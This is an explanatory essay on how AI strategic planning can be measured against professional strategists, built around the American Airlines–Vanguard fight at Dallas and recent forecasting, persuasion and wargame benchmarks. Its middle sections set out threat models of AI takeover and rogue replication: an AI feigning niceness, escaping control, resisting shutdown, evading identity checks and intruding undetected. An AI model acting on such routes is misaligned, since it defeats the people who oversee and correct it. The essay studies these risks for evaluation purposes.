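# Measuring AI strategic planning against professional strategists, and what it says about autonomous operation

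## What planning against an opponent involves, and who counts as a professional

Strategic planning means choosing and revising a course of action towards a distant goal when other parties' choices affect the outcome. Generals, executives, campaign managers and champion game players do it for a living. AI researchers have tested machines at it since the first chess programs, and now test the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants in strategy games, simulated businesses and military exercises. They compare the results with those of human professionals, partly because an AI system acting without human direction might have to plan against people trying to stop it.

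Competition between two airlines illustrates planning against an opponent. In January 1995 Vanguard Airlines, a low-cost start-up, began flying three round trips a day between Dallas/Fort Worth and Kansas City. American Airlines, whose largest hub was at Dallas, already flew eight and charged an average of $108 one way. According to *United States of America v. AMR Corporation*, the US Department of Justice's 1999 antitrust complaint, American matched Vanguard's fares, lowering its own average to $80 by April, and then added six more daily round trips between May and July. Vanguard cut back to one round trip a day and ended its nonstop service in December. Over the next six months American's average fare ranged from $112 to $147. In September 1996 Vanguard announced a larger return, with nonstop flights from Dallas to Kansas City, Cincinnati and Phoenix. Within days American planned extra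 flights on all three routes, and in November Vanguard abandoned Cincinnati and Phoenix.

The complaint gives only the government's account, and the government lost the case. Writing for the appeal court in *United States of America v. AMR Corporation*, Lucero (2003) upheld the ruling for American because the government had no adequate evidence of pricing below cost. But his outline of events is much the same as the complaint's, and he notes that American overrode its own capacity-planning models, which had shown that the extra flights would be unprofitable.

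If Vanguard's managers had forecast their revenue from the $108 fare, the forecast would have failed, because the fare depended on whether Vanguard entered the route. This is common in the industry. *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2005) covers 704 routes that Southwest Airlines threatened to enter between 1993 and 2004. By the time Southwest was operating at both ends of a route, but not yet flying between them, the incumbents' fares had fallen 17% below their earlier level. They ended up 29% below it after Southwest began to fly, so more than half of the fall came before the first flight. Planning means choosing what to do, and a forecast that ignores that choice will be wrong when an opponent responds to it.

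A tactic is smaller than a plan. American offered its matching fares on flights timed to bracket Vanguard's connecting flights. This was a clever tactic, but whether driving Vanguard out was worth the money was a separate question. The historian Lawrence Freedman, interviewed in Prospect's *The art of creating power* (2013), associates tactics with short-term engagements. He also denies that strategy is long-term planning, because other people have wills of their own. This is a good objection to a plan fixed in advance, but a weaker one to a plan whose author expects interference and means to revise it. Freedman himself, in an interview with the consulting firm BCG, repeats Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is essential.

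A long-horizon task can be done without an opponent, meaning a party that gains from the planner's failure and changes its behaviour in response to the plan. Vanguard had to lease gates, hire crews and build a timetable, which is months of work with many interdependent steps but no opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Only the rock's mass and the slope matter when kicking the rock, whereas the person may see the kick coming and step aside or kick back.

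### The parts of the ability

A distant goal is of little use until the planner turns it into nearer ones. According to the government, American's distant goal was to protect the high fares at its hub, where it feared a low-cost airline would build a small hub of its own. The nearer goal was to keep each newcomer from filling enough seats to break even. That is a good intermediate goal because the planner can check it every month and knows what follows if it succeeds. An intermediate goal also gives the opponent something to attack. Vanguard needed full planes on its first route before it could afford a second, and American could see that too.

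Modelling the opponent means having a view of what the other side wants, what it can afford and how it will reply. American treated its low-cost rivals differently. It judged Southwest too well established to be driven out, so it set fares on their shared routes as if the competition would last, but against Vanguard it added flights. Researchers who study AI models use the term more loosely. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which models played a repeated game of cooperating or defecting and gave a short reason for every move. Two other models then sorted a sample of 3,195 reasons. They agreed in about 87% of cases on whether a reason involved opponent modelling, but they applied different standards. One counted only an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's type or strategy, while the other counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's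 past moves. The strict standard is better, because the loose one would count an airline that merely reacts to a rival's fare cut by cutting its own.

A winning score also doesn't show that the winner understood its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a model predicts the opponent's next action, how it responds, and what payoff it gets. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the probabilities of opponents' actions. The trained model did better when they also told it what kind of opponent it faced. When it had to work that out from the history of play, as it would outside the laboratory, the improvement varied from one opponent to another.

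Opponents hide much of what a planner wants to know. American looked into the newcomers' finances, worked out their break-even loads and had staff count passengers at the departure gates. *RTSGameBench* (2026) gives AI models a version of this problem in a real-time strategy game. The model must destroy a target inside a fortified base. It cannot see the base's layout at the start, so it has to infer the defences from what its units encounter. If they meet strong anti-aircraft guns, for instance, an air attack is a poor choice. The exercise tests inference from partial evidence, but it lasts ten minutes at most, so it reveals little about planning over a long period.

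Committing resources early gives an opponent a chance to respond, but it can also deter them. The Department of Justice lists ticket counters, gates, baggage handling and advertising as spending that a new airline cannot recover, while a hub airline can change its fares or add seats almost overnight. The incumbent can therefore see what the newcomer does before responding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's telling of the Cortez story illustrates deterrence. Cortez burned his ships where the Aztecs could see them, which left his own men no retreat and persuaded the Aztecs that so confident a commander must have good reasons. There is weak evidence of a similar effect in the airline data. On routes that Southwest was certain to enter, incumbents did not appear to cut fares sharply in advance, perhaps because they could no longer deter its entry, though Goolsbee and Syverson had too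 few such routes to be sure.

A planner can also commit to a belief too early. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) considers an analyst tracing a cyberattack who settles on an explanation before the evidence warrants it. An attacker who foresees the analyst's reasoning can stage evidence that leads to the wrong conclusion.

Concealment is the least intuitive part of planning against an opponent, and the encyclopedia illustrates it with a problem simple enough to solve. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one lies under a cliff whose falling rocks kill one traveller in ten, and one has cobras that kill one in five. If he were alone, he would take the safe bridge. But an armed pursuer on the far bank is also choosing a bridge, and she will certainly kill him if they choose the same one. She can work out any good reason he has for choosing a particular bridge, and wait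 for him there.

A pursuer who knows that the fugitive always takes the safest bridge will catch him every time, although he would always survive that bridge without her. He should therefore choose at random, in the right proportions. If *p* is the probability that he takes a given bridge and *s* is his chance of surviving the crossing itself (1 for the safe bridge, 0.9 for the rocks and 0.8 for the cobras), a pursuer waiting there reduces his overall chance of survival by *p × s*. She should wait wherever that product is largest, so he does best to make it equal at all three bridges. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, he should take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%. He then survives with a probability of about 60% wherever she waits, assuming she wants him dead and doesn't care whether she or the bridge kills him.

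Businesses cannot always hide this way. An airline has to announce a route to sell tickets for it, and Southwest announced its arrival at Washington Dulles six months ahead.

Finally, the planner must revise the plan when the opponent adapts, which is harder than getting around an obstacle because the opponent may adapt again. American planned for this when it faced Sun Jet, another small airline at Dallas. It chose a moderate response and decided in advance to reconsider if Sun Jet added flights on its existing routes or opened new routes out of Dallas. In October 1996 Sun Jet added a third round trip to Long Beach, and in November it announced a new route to Oakland, which it never flew. American made more cheap seats available and then resumed its Long Beach route, which it had dropped two years earlier as unprofitable. Vanguard eventually revised its plan too, retreating to Kansas City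 and starting to build a small hub there, where American's Dallas schedule would not affect it.

### Definitions for testing AI systems

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, two of which bear directly on strategic planning. One is "long-horizon planning". A model with this capability can make plans, within and across many domains, with many steps that unfold over a long time or at least depend closely on one another. It can also "sensibly adapt its plans in light of unexpected obstacles or adversaries" and plan in new settings without relying heavily on trial and error.

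The definition therefore already includes opponents. The last condition is the most severe. Vanguard, for example, had two attempts at Dallas, and the first took most of a year.

"Political strategy" has its own entry, defined as the "social modelling and planning necessary for an actor to gain and exercise political influence" in settings with several actors and a rich social context. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that this could include scoring well in forecasting competitions on world affairs or political negotiations. That is an odd example, because someone who forecasts elections well may have no idea how to win one. Prediction is part of strategy, but the definition also requires planning.

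The tests in common use have moved further from these definitions. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks*, a web page that tracks progress on dangerous capabilities, quotes the clause about adversaries but measures long-horizon planning with the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The tasks are mostly software work with no opponent. As its measure of political strategy, the page uses ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. Reviews of the risk evidence also leave out planning against opponents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and persuasion, but not this one.

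The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program trained for one game. On its own, a general-purpose model typically takes in text or images and returns text. To run an airline for a simulated year, it needs software, called a harness, that reports the fares, stores its notes and carries out its orders. A model connected to tools and memory so that it can take a series of actions is called an agent. A poor harness can make a capable model perform badly. A match against professionals tests capability, which *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines as what a model can do when evaluators push it to its limit with tools and supporting software. The paper distinguishes capability from propensity, which is what a model tends to do by default.

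Many specialised game systems learn by self-play: the system plays copies of itself and adjusts its play based on the results, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves. This works well when a computer can run the game millions of times. But self-play is trial and error on a large scale, so victories alone would not show that a system meets the definition of long-horizon planning above. When people cannot repeat the real contest many times, they use a wargame, an exercise in which players take the sides in a conflict and make decisions, and an adjudicator (a person, a rule set or a model) determines what happens. Armies use wargames most, but two teams could also play the Kansas City route as a wargame with a spreadsheet.

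### Who could serve as the professional

A professional strategist is someone whose paid work or top-level competition consists of planning against opponents. The term covers champion players, staff officers who plan military campaigns, corporate strategists and political campaign managers. Their skill can be assessed much better in some of these groups than in others.

In the Prospect interview, Freedman calls strategy the art of creating power, by which he means getting more out of a situation than the starting resources would lead one to expect. By this standard, American's defeat of Vanguard is weak evidence of strategic skill, since American carried 70% of the nonstop passengers at Dallas and Vanguard was a start-up. To credit a planner with skill, one has to know what an ordinary planner would have achieved from the same position and see the planner do better more than once or twice.

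Champion game players easily qualify as professionals. A chess grandmaster has played hundreds or thousands of recorded games from near-equal positions against opponents of known strength, and their Elo rating, which is computed from match results, predicts their expected score against the next opponent. Top players of poker and computer strategy games also have long records, although poker involves enough luck that it takes a great many hands to distinguish a good player from a lucky one. Such a record proves skill only at the game played.

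Staff officers are at the other extreme. Most never plan a war, those who do may plan only one or two, and the opposing armies are seldom equal. Superiors promote officers on schooling, exercises and judgement. This may well pick out able planners, but rank reflects the superiors' opinions rather than a measured record. An evaluator could build such a record from wargames if the same officers played the same scenarios often enough.

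Companies publish audited profits, but these reflect the performance of the whole firm, which makes it hard to judge individual strategists. American Airlines, for example, developed its policy towards low-cost airlines over several years of staff work, and senior management revised and approved it at a meeting in February 1996. The airline's strong hub and ample cash would have made any of the people involved look like a good strategist. Corporate strategists therefore have reputations, sometimes deserved, rather than individual records of results.

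Campaign managers fall between the champion and the officer in how well their skill can be measured. An election has a fixed date, a counted result and an opponent who wants the manager to fail. An analyst could roughly measure a manager's skill by comparing the candidate's vote with what the district's past voting would predict. But a manager runs few large campaigns in a career, and the candidate, the money and the national mood also affect the result.

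An evaluator who requires proven skill will therefore mostly recruit game players. People who plan against opponents in war, business and politics have knowledge that no player has, but their careers do not provide a measure of their skill, so the evaluator would have to measure it during the test.

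## Why operating without human direction may depend on this ability

Vanguard struggled at Dallas because a larger, richer company already dominated the airport and could answer every move it made. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would face a similar problem. Autonomous operation means that an AI system acts in the world for a sustained period without human direction, whether or not anyone authorised its actions. An AI with its owner's approval, such as one running a shop for them, faces ordinary competitors, but one acting without anyone's approval also faces the developer, the banks, the police and anyone else who wants to switch it off.

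The argument that such an AI would need strategic planning has three premises:

1. People and institutions would notice an AI acting without authorisation and change their behaviour to stop it.
2. To last, the AI would have to get through many steps that they contest.
3. Nothing else the AI is good at could make up for planning badly against them.

If all three premises are true, an AI's skill at planning against opponents limits how far it can get, and comparing that skill with professionals' gives us some evidence about the danger. The third is the weakest, and people who make the argument often leave it unstated.

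### Where the argument comes from

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Strategizing here means strategic planning, which an AI would use to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition.

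Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that beat a general at a wargame would fall far short of that. His takeover scenario also puts much of the planning in a period of secrecy, when the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control if it has to. It acts openly only afterwards, so its opponents would not know at first that they were in a contest. Few games test planning against unaware opponents, because players know they are playing.

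The summary also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be a better comparison. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) objects that Bostrom sometimes uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and that this skill alone would not enable a machine to do science, use language well or manipulate people. Today's general-purpose models raise the opposite doubt, because they have ample language ability and technical knowledge, but their ability to plan over long periods remains in question.

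*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) explains why opposition matters by comparing AI with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas an AI seeking power would, and would work to undermine the people who wanted to stop it. The paper focuses on systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A system with this awareness could predict about as well as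 a human what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals at Go, has the second property but lacks the third, because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith is unsure whether AlphaStar, which plays the computer strategy game StarCraft, plans in the required sense. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't plan in that sense unless it produces the plan to promote some objective.

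A win over professional strategists could therefore establish advanced capability if the contest resembled business, military or political strategy closely enough for the same skill to bring power in the real world. It would be some evidence of agentic planning but very little evidence of strategic awareness. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability also requires only "some set of tasks", so an AI could meet it through hacking alone, which already counts against the third premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument premise by premise, but replaces strategic awareness with the question of whether some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. That is easier to test, but a system could know that it was in use and still be unable to predict what its opponents would do next.

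In rogue replication, a less sweeping scenario than a takeover, an AI copies itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control, pays for them with money it has earned or stolen, and keeps spreading. People disagree about how easily defenders could cut off its supply of computers. Defenders would have to vet every customer who rents a server with eight high-end AI chips, and there are many. But the largest models may not fit on one such server, so a rogue copy might need several linked together, which would make it easier to detect.

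In the scenario, a cloud company's identity check is at first an obstacle, since it is the same for everybody and doesn't change when one customer gets round it. The company becomes an opponent when it notices a run of false identities and changes the check. The first premise therefore holds from the moment somebody notices, and an AI that stays hidden deals mostly with obstacles. The second premise holds only for an AI that has to keep operating. An AI that could do its damage in an afternoon might finish before anybody responded.

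### A chain of twenty steps

Suppose a plan has twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and the planner gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the plan is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

An opponent who learns makes this much worse. If the success rate drops by one percentage point with each step, from 95% on the first to 76% on the twentieth, the chance of completing the plan falls to about 4%. If the opponent doesn't learn and the planner can retry each failed step once, again with a 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens once in 400 times. The chance of completing all twenty steps then rises to about 95%.

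If a planner succeeds at a step on the first try with probability *p*, and a retry after a failure succeeds with probability *r*, it gets through the step with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. It gets through twenty steps with the same *p* and *r* with probability (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)²⁰.

| The twenty steps | Chance of completing them all |
|---|---|
| 95% each, no retry | 36% |
| 99% each, no retry | 82% |
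| From 95% down to 76%, no retry | 4% |
| 95% each, one retry at 95% | 95% |
| 80% each, one retry at 80% | 44% |
| 95% each, one retry at 50% | 60% |
| From 95% down to 76%, one retry at the same odds | 61% |

Raising the first-try success rate from 95% to 99% eliminates four-fifths of the planner's mistakes, but helps less than one good retry at every step. A planner that fails a fifth of the time but can try again does better than a more reliable one that can't. Recovery and the opponent's response both matter more here than the first-try rate.

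They are also connected, because the opponent learns from a failed attempt what the planner is after. The retry then no longer has the same odds. If the retry works half the time, the figure is 60%, and if it never works, the figure is back at 36%. Vanguard's experience suggests how quickly *r* can fall. American took months to add flights against Vanguard's first attempt at Dallas, and only days to plan them against the second.

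The one-point rate of learning and the independence of the steps are both assumptions chosen for illustration. Steps can share a cause of failure. For example, a planner with a wrong idea of how banks detect fraud will fail at every step that involves a bank. In the extreme case where the twenty steps all succeed or all fail together, the chance of completing them is 95%, even without retries. A good strategist would also look for a plan with fewer contested steps. Still, the formula shows what is missing from tasks without an opponent, like most of METR's. Those tasks can measure how often a model succeeds and how well it recovers from its own mistakes, but they can't measure *r* when somebody has seen the first attempt and is waiting for the second.

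### Does planning far ahead pay?

If the world is unpredictable enough, even an excellent planner may gain little by looking far ahead. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), use this to argue against Bostrom's idea of strategizing as a superpower. They call a goal short-term if somebody can judge the result on its own merits, as with writing software, designing a bridge or winning a game of chess. Long-term goals involve long periods, great complexity and many people, as with maximising a company's value over the next decade.

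They think that superior information processing helps a great deal with short-term goals, but that with long-term goals uncertainty accumulates until the most sophisticated model predicts no better than a rule of thumb. Elaborate weather models similarly lose their advantage over simple ones when forecasting distant dates. They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

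Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who went on to run companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above it. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. One might give this evidence little weight, because boards also choose chief executives for their contacts and temperament, and because we cannot infer from the scores how a mind well outside the human range would do the job.

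Their argument about who the AI would compete against is stronger. An AI with long-term goals would face people using their own short-term AIs to secure computers, check code and analyse decisions. The AI should therefore be compared with people who have such help, because a win over an unaided professional would overstate its advantage.

The argument from unpredictability is weakened by mostly treating planning as prediction. A planner who can't see beyond three months can set a three-month goal and then look again, as American did with Sun Jet. Uncertainty also lowers *p* in the chain of steps for everyone, including the people trying to stop the plan, and gives little indication of who will recover faster. Barak and Edelman argue against what they call "three-dimensional chess", an elaborate strategy that works only if the planner follows it to the end. They are probably right that it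 would fare badly in the real world, but a patient planner who keeps revising doesn't need it. One reader commented on the essay that an AI has to find only one such strategy that works. That is true, but the AI would also have to know in advance which one would work.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers can train an AI to plan over long periods by rewarding success. If each step carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, as in the 36% above. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, could get around this in training because a game, unlike the real world, lets the system return to an earlier position and try a different move.

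### Forecasting against the best people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities are useful to a strategist, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI's strategic advantage would be smaller than Bostrom supposed. Both predictions were put to serious tests in 2026.

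On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning system in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing. It beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

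The human entrants, however, were not necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) published projections in which AI would pass its professionals by the middle of 2027.

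So far, the best systems have roughly caught up with trained forecasters, which is compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The savings in time and money are much larger than any gain in accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from the best human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

The forecasting evidence is also relevant to Barak and Edelman's claim about distant goals. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the same article, found that the best forecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skilled forecasters can therefore make useful predictions further ahead, at least within a year. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. A forecaster at Mantic, another of the start-ups,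 thinks human judgement is still better over periods of years, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

Some of these companies have found a version of the reset that Barak and Edelman thought the real world lacked. They give a bot the information available at some past date, let it forecast what came next, change its instructions and run it again. This works because a forecast made today about last year can't alter what happened. A planner can't practise on the past in the same way, because a different plan might have changed what happened. The record of Dallas in 1995 shows how American responded to three daily flights from Vanguard, but not how it would have responded to six.

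The Metaculus Cup also doesn't test planning against an opponent, because nobody changed the price of oil to make a bot's forecast wrong. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, come a little closer to testing it, because another trader profits from the forecaster's mistake. One developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the most successful of a great many traders will have spectacular results. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, had made 6% on $100,000 since June.

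### Persuasion against the best people

The persuasion evidence is better because the researchers recruited experts, paid them to win and measured both sides on the same task. Researchers mainly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again.

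The AI systems changed opinions more than every group of humans did. They moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics themselves. In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked for donations to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

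The researchers then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

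Barak and Edelman had been sceptical that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and mentioned how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone. The experiment partly supports their view, since the AI did no better than the debaters when limited to the same speed, but that limit doesn't apply outside an experiment.

Participants were asked only to change an opinion or give up some of a £1 bonus, not to break a rule at work or hand over a password, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people against their own interests is still open. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither group's effect on donations had lasted. An AI that needed someone's help for a year would have to keep persuading them, but the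 fading would hardly matter if it needed only a single payment approved that afternoon.

There was also no opponent to argue the other side, and the listeners gained nothing if the persuader failed. A security officer who already suspects the AI, by contrast, would have colleagues to consult and a reason to distrust whatever it wrote. The researchers point out that the persuaders were strangers to their audience, and that the AI's lead might not hold against persuaders the audience knows and trusts.

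### Could speed, numbers or technical skill replace strategy?

Both results cast doubt on the third premise. In persuasion, the AI beat experts by producing more text faster. In forecasting, *Tetlock Among the Machines* rates AI's judgement as generally worse than humans' and attributes its success to speed and capacity, since a model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. An AI that can match experts at forecasting and beat them at persuasion without better judgement might also use speed and capacity to make up for mediocre strategy.

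Running many copies could also help. The planner facing a learning opponent had about a 4% chance of completing its twenty steps. If fifty copies each had an independent 4% chance, the probability that at least one would finish is about 87%. That independence is unlikely, because copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and the first one caught would teach the defenders how to catch the rest. Using more copies can even make results worse when they have to agree on an answer. In the forecasting contest Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots did far worse against the professionals than the ten best did. Combining forecasts is different from making fifty separate attempts, but the contest shows that somebody still has to choose which copies to rely on.

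Technical skill is the most worrying substitute for strategy, because it can let an AI avoid facing an opponent at all. Vanguard couldn't fly into Dallas without American noticing, but a computer network's defenders can't respond to an intruder they haven't found. An AI that left no trace could take a great deal before they responded, even if it were a poor strategist. It would need strategy later to keep what it had taken.

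Weak play against professional strategists would therefore be evidence against the routes that depend on outplanning people who are already responding. It would not show that a model is safe, because routes that depend on speed, stealth or numbers would remain open. To find out how much of a model's performance comes from speed, evaluators can borrow the persuasion study's method and run the same contest twice, once at the model's own pace and once at a human pace. If the model's advantage disappears at the human pace, its planning is no better than the professionals', but it would still have the advantage against any real opponent who could not slow it down.

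## Choosing a contest that tests long-term planning

An evaluator could turn the fight over Dallas into a game, with one player running American and another running Vanguard. The evaluator would have to decide how many months the game lasts, how much each airline sees of the other's accounts, whether a third airline takes part, whether the players may talk, and whether they pick moves from a list or write their own orders. Most of these decisions involve a tradeoff between realism and a clear winner. For example, a chess game has an undisputed result but little resemblance to a staff officer's work, while a military exercise is much closer to the job but officers can argue afterwards about who won.

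### Long tasks without an opponent

The cheapest option is to leave out the opponent and set a long task. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this kind, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve puts the model's chance of success at

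1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The model itself may finish much sooner than the person.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR has since put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and, in May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a limit the strongest models have now reached.

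Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidier than real work. They scored the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, one of which is whether anything exploits the solver's mistakes, as an opponent would. But the tasks did not involve other agents, and the researchers expected that competition would make them harder. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but this doesn't show how much harder an opponent would make them, because the messiness score combines exploited mistakes with other difficulties, such as scarce resources.

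A time horizon also has no clear meaning in a contest. It measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, which in a contest depends on the opponent. A strong chess player may checkmate a beginner in five minutes but never checkmate a grandmaster. An evaluator who adds an opponent therefore has to report the opponent's strength as well as the contest's length.

### Length, secrecy and the number of sides

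A contest tests long-term planning only if early decisions affect later ones. If both poker players start every hand with the same chips, a thousand hands are a thousand short contests. The game must also run long enough for investments to pay off. American's extra flights paid off only after Vanguard had left, so a game that stopped in July 1995 would have scored American's plan as a waste of money.

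Longer games leave time for fewer repetitions. If a professional needs two days for each game, twenty games take forty days of an expert's time, and a player who wins ten of them could plausibly have a true win rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. One compromise is to play the same game at several lengths against the same opponents. If a model keeps up with them over ten turns but not over a hundred, length is the likely cause.

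The scoring must not penalize patience either. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) tests models in two-sided battles, and one of its ratings rewards quick victories. That is reasonable in a test of tactics, but it would underrate a player who spent an hour building an unassailable position. The benchmark also runs battles both in turns and in real time. Models that reason at length led in the turn-based battles but often lost in real time.

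Hidden information gives players a reason to scout and a chance to bluff. It also lets bad decisions win by luck, so the evaluator needs more games to tell who is better. Revealing information can help isolate a skill. In one of the small games in *RTSGameBench*, the player knows in advance which units will be in each wave of attackers, so poor scouting can't explain a defeat. At the hardest level, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, won 4 of 30 games, and people using the same controls won 6 of 10.

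In a contest with more than two sides, a player may have to decide which opponent to fight first, and this seems to be hard for current models. Gemini 3.7 Flash won every duel against the game's easiest built-in opponents, but only 20% of its free-for-alls against three of them. A player no better than those opponents would win about 25%. People won all ten of the free-for-alls they played.

The result of a game with many sides is also harder to interpret, because a losing player can decide which of the others wins. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) deals with part of this problem. In its conquest game, one person negotiates with and fights three AI players. After 82 such games, the researchers had AI players alone replay the same starting positions. They could then compare each person's result with an average AI player's result from the same position, which is close to the standard that Freedman's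 definition of strategy requires.

Letting the players talk brings in bargaining, threats and broken promises, which take up much of a strategist's time. Talk adds little to a two-sided game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, since neither has a reason to believe the other. With three or more players, it can decide the game, as it does in the board game Diplomacy. But an AI might then win by writing more text faster, as it did against the debaters, without planning any better than the other players. Playing the same game with and without messages would show how much of the AI's lead depends on messaging.

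The evaluator must also decide what counts as a move. With a fixed menu, a computer can run the game and determine the result, but players may see options they wouldn't have thought of and can't choose any the designer left out. For example, a menu might not have included American's tactic of matching Vanguard's fares on flights scheduled before and after Vanguard's. If players write their own orders, they can attempt anything, but an adjudicator has to decide what happens, so the winner depends partly on that judgement. *From Winning to Understanding* (2026), a benchmark built on the computer game Red Alert, falls between these two approaches. The model issues a limited number of broad orders, and software carries them out the same way for every model.

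### Questions instead of play

Asking questions about strategy takes fewer resources than playing out a game. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws 1,208 questions from records of wargames on MiaoSuan, a platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. Some questions cover the current position, some cover an opponent's goals or next actions, and the rest ask for a plan. The researchers also recruited about 150 people, from beginners to national-level players and instructors in military strategy.

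On the planning questions, the elite players scored 92.3 out of 100, the experts 80.7, the best model (GPT-4.1) 60.0 and the ordinary players 45.0. On the questions about opponents, even the ordinary players scored 77.9, against 49.1 for the best model, DeepSeek R1. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the gaps are out of date. The method also has weaknesses that testing newer models would not fix.

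Another AI model marked the plans, scoring them on clarity and completeness as well as sound strategy. Fluent writing could therefore raise a model's score, which may partly explain why some models beat the ordinary players at planning but none did at understanding opponents. Nobody had to carry out the plans. Yin and colleagues report that models were right 60–70% of the time about sequences of 50 to 100 steps, but only 35–40% of the time about whole campaigns. This suggests that models have trouble with length, but a campaign on paper doesn't test them against an opponent who responds.

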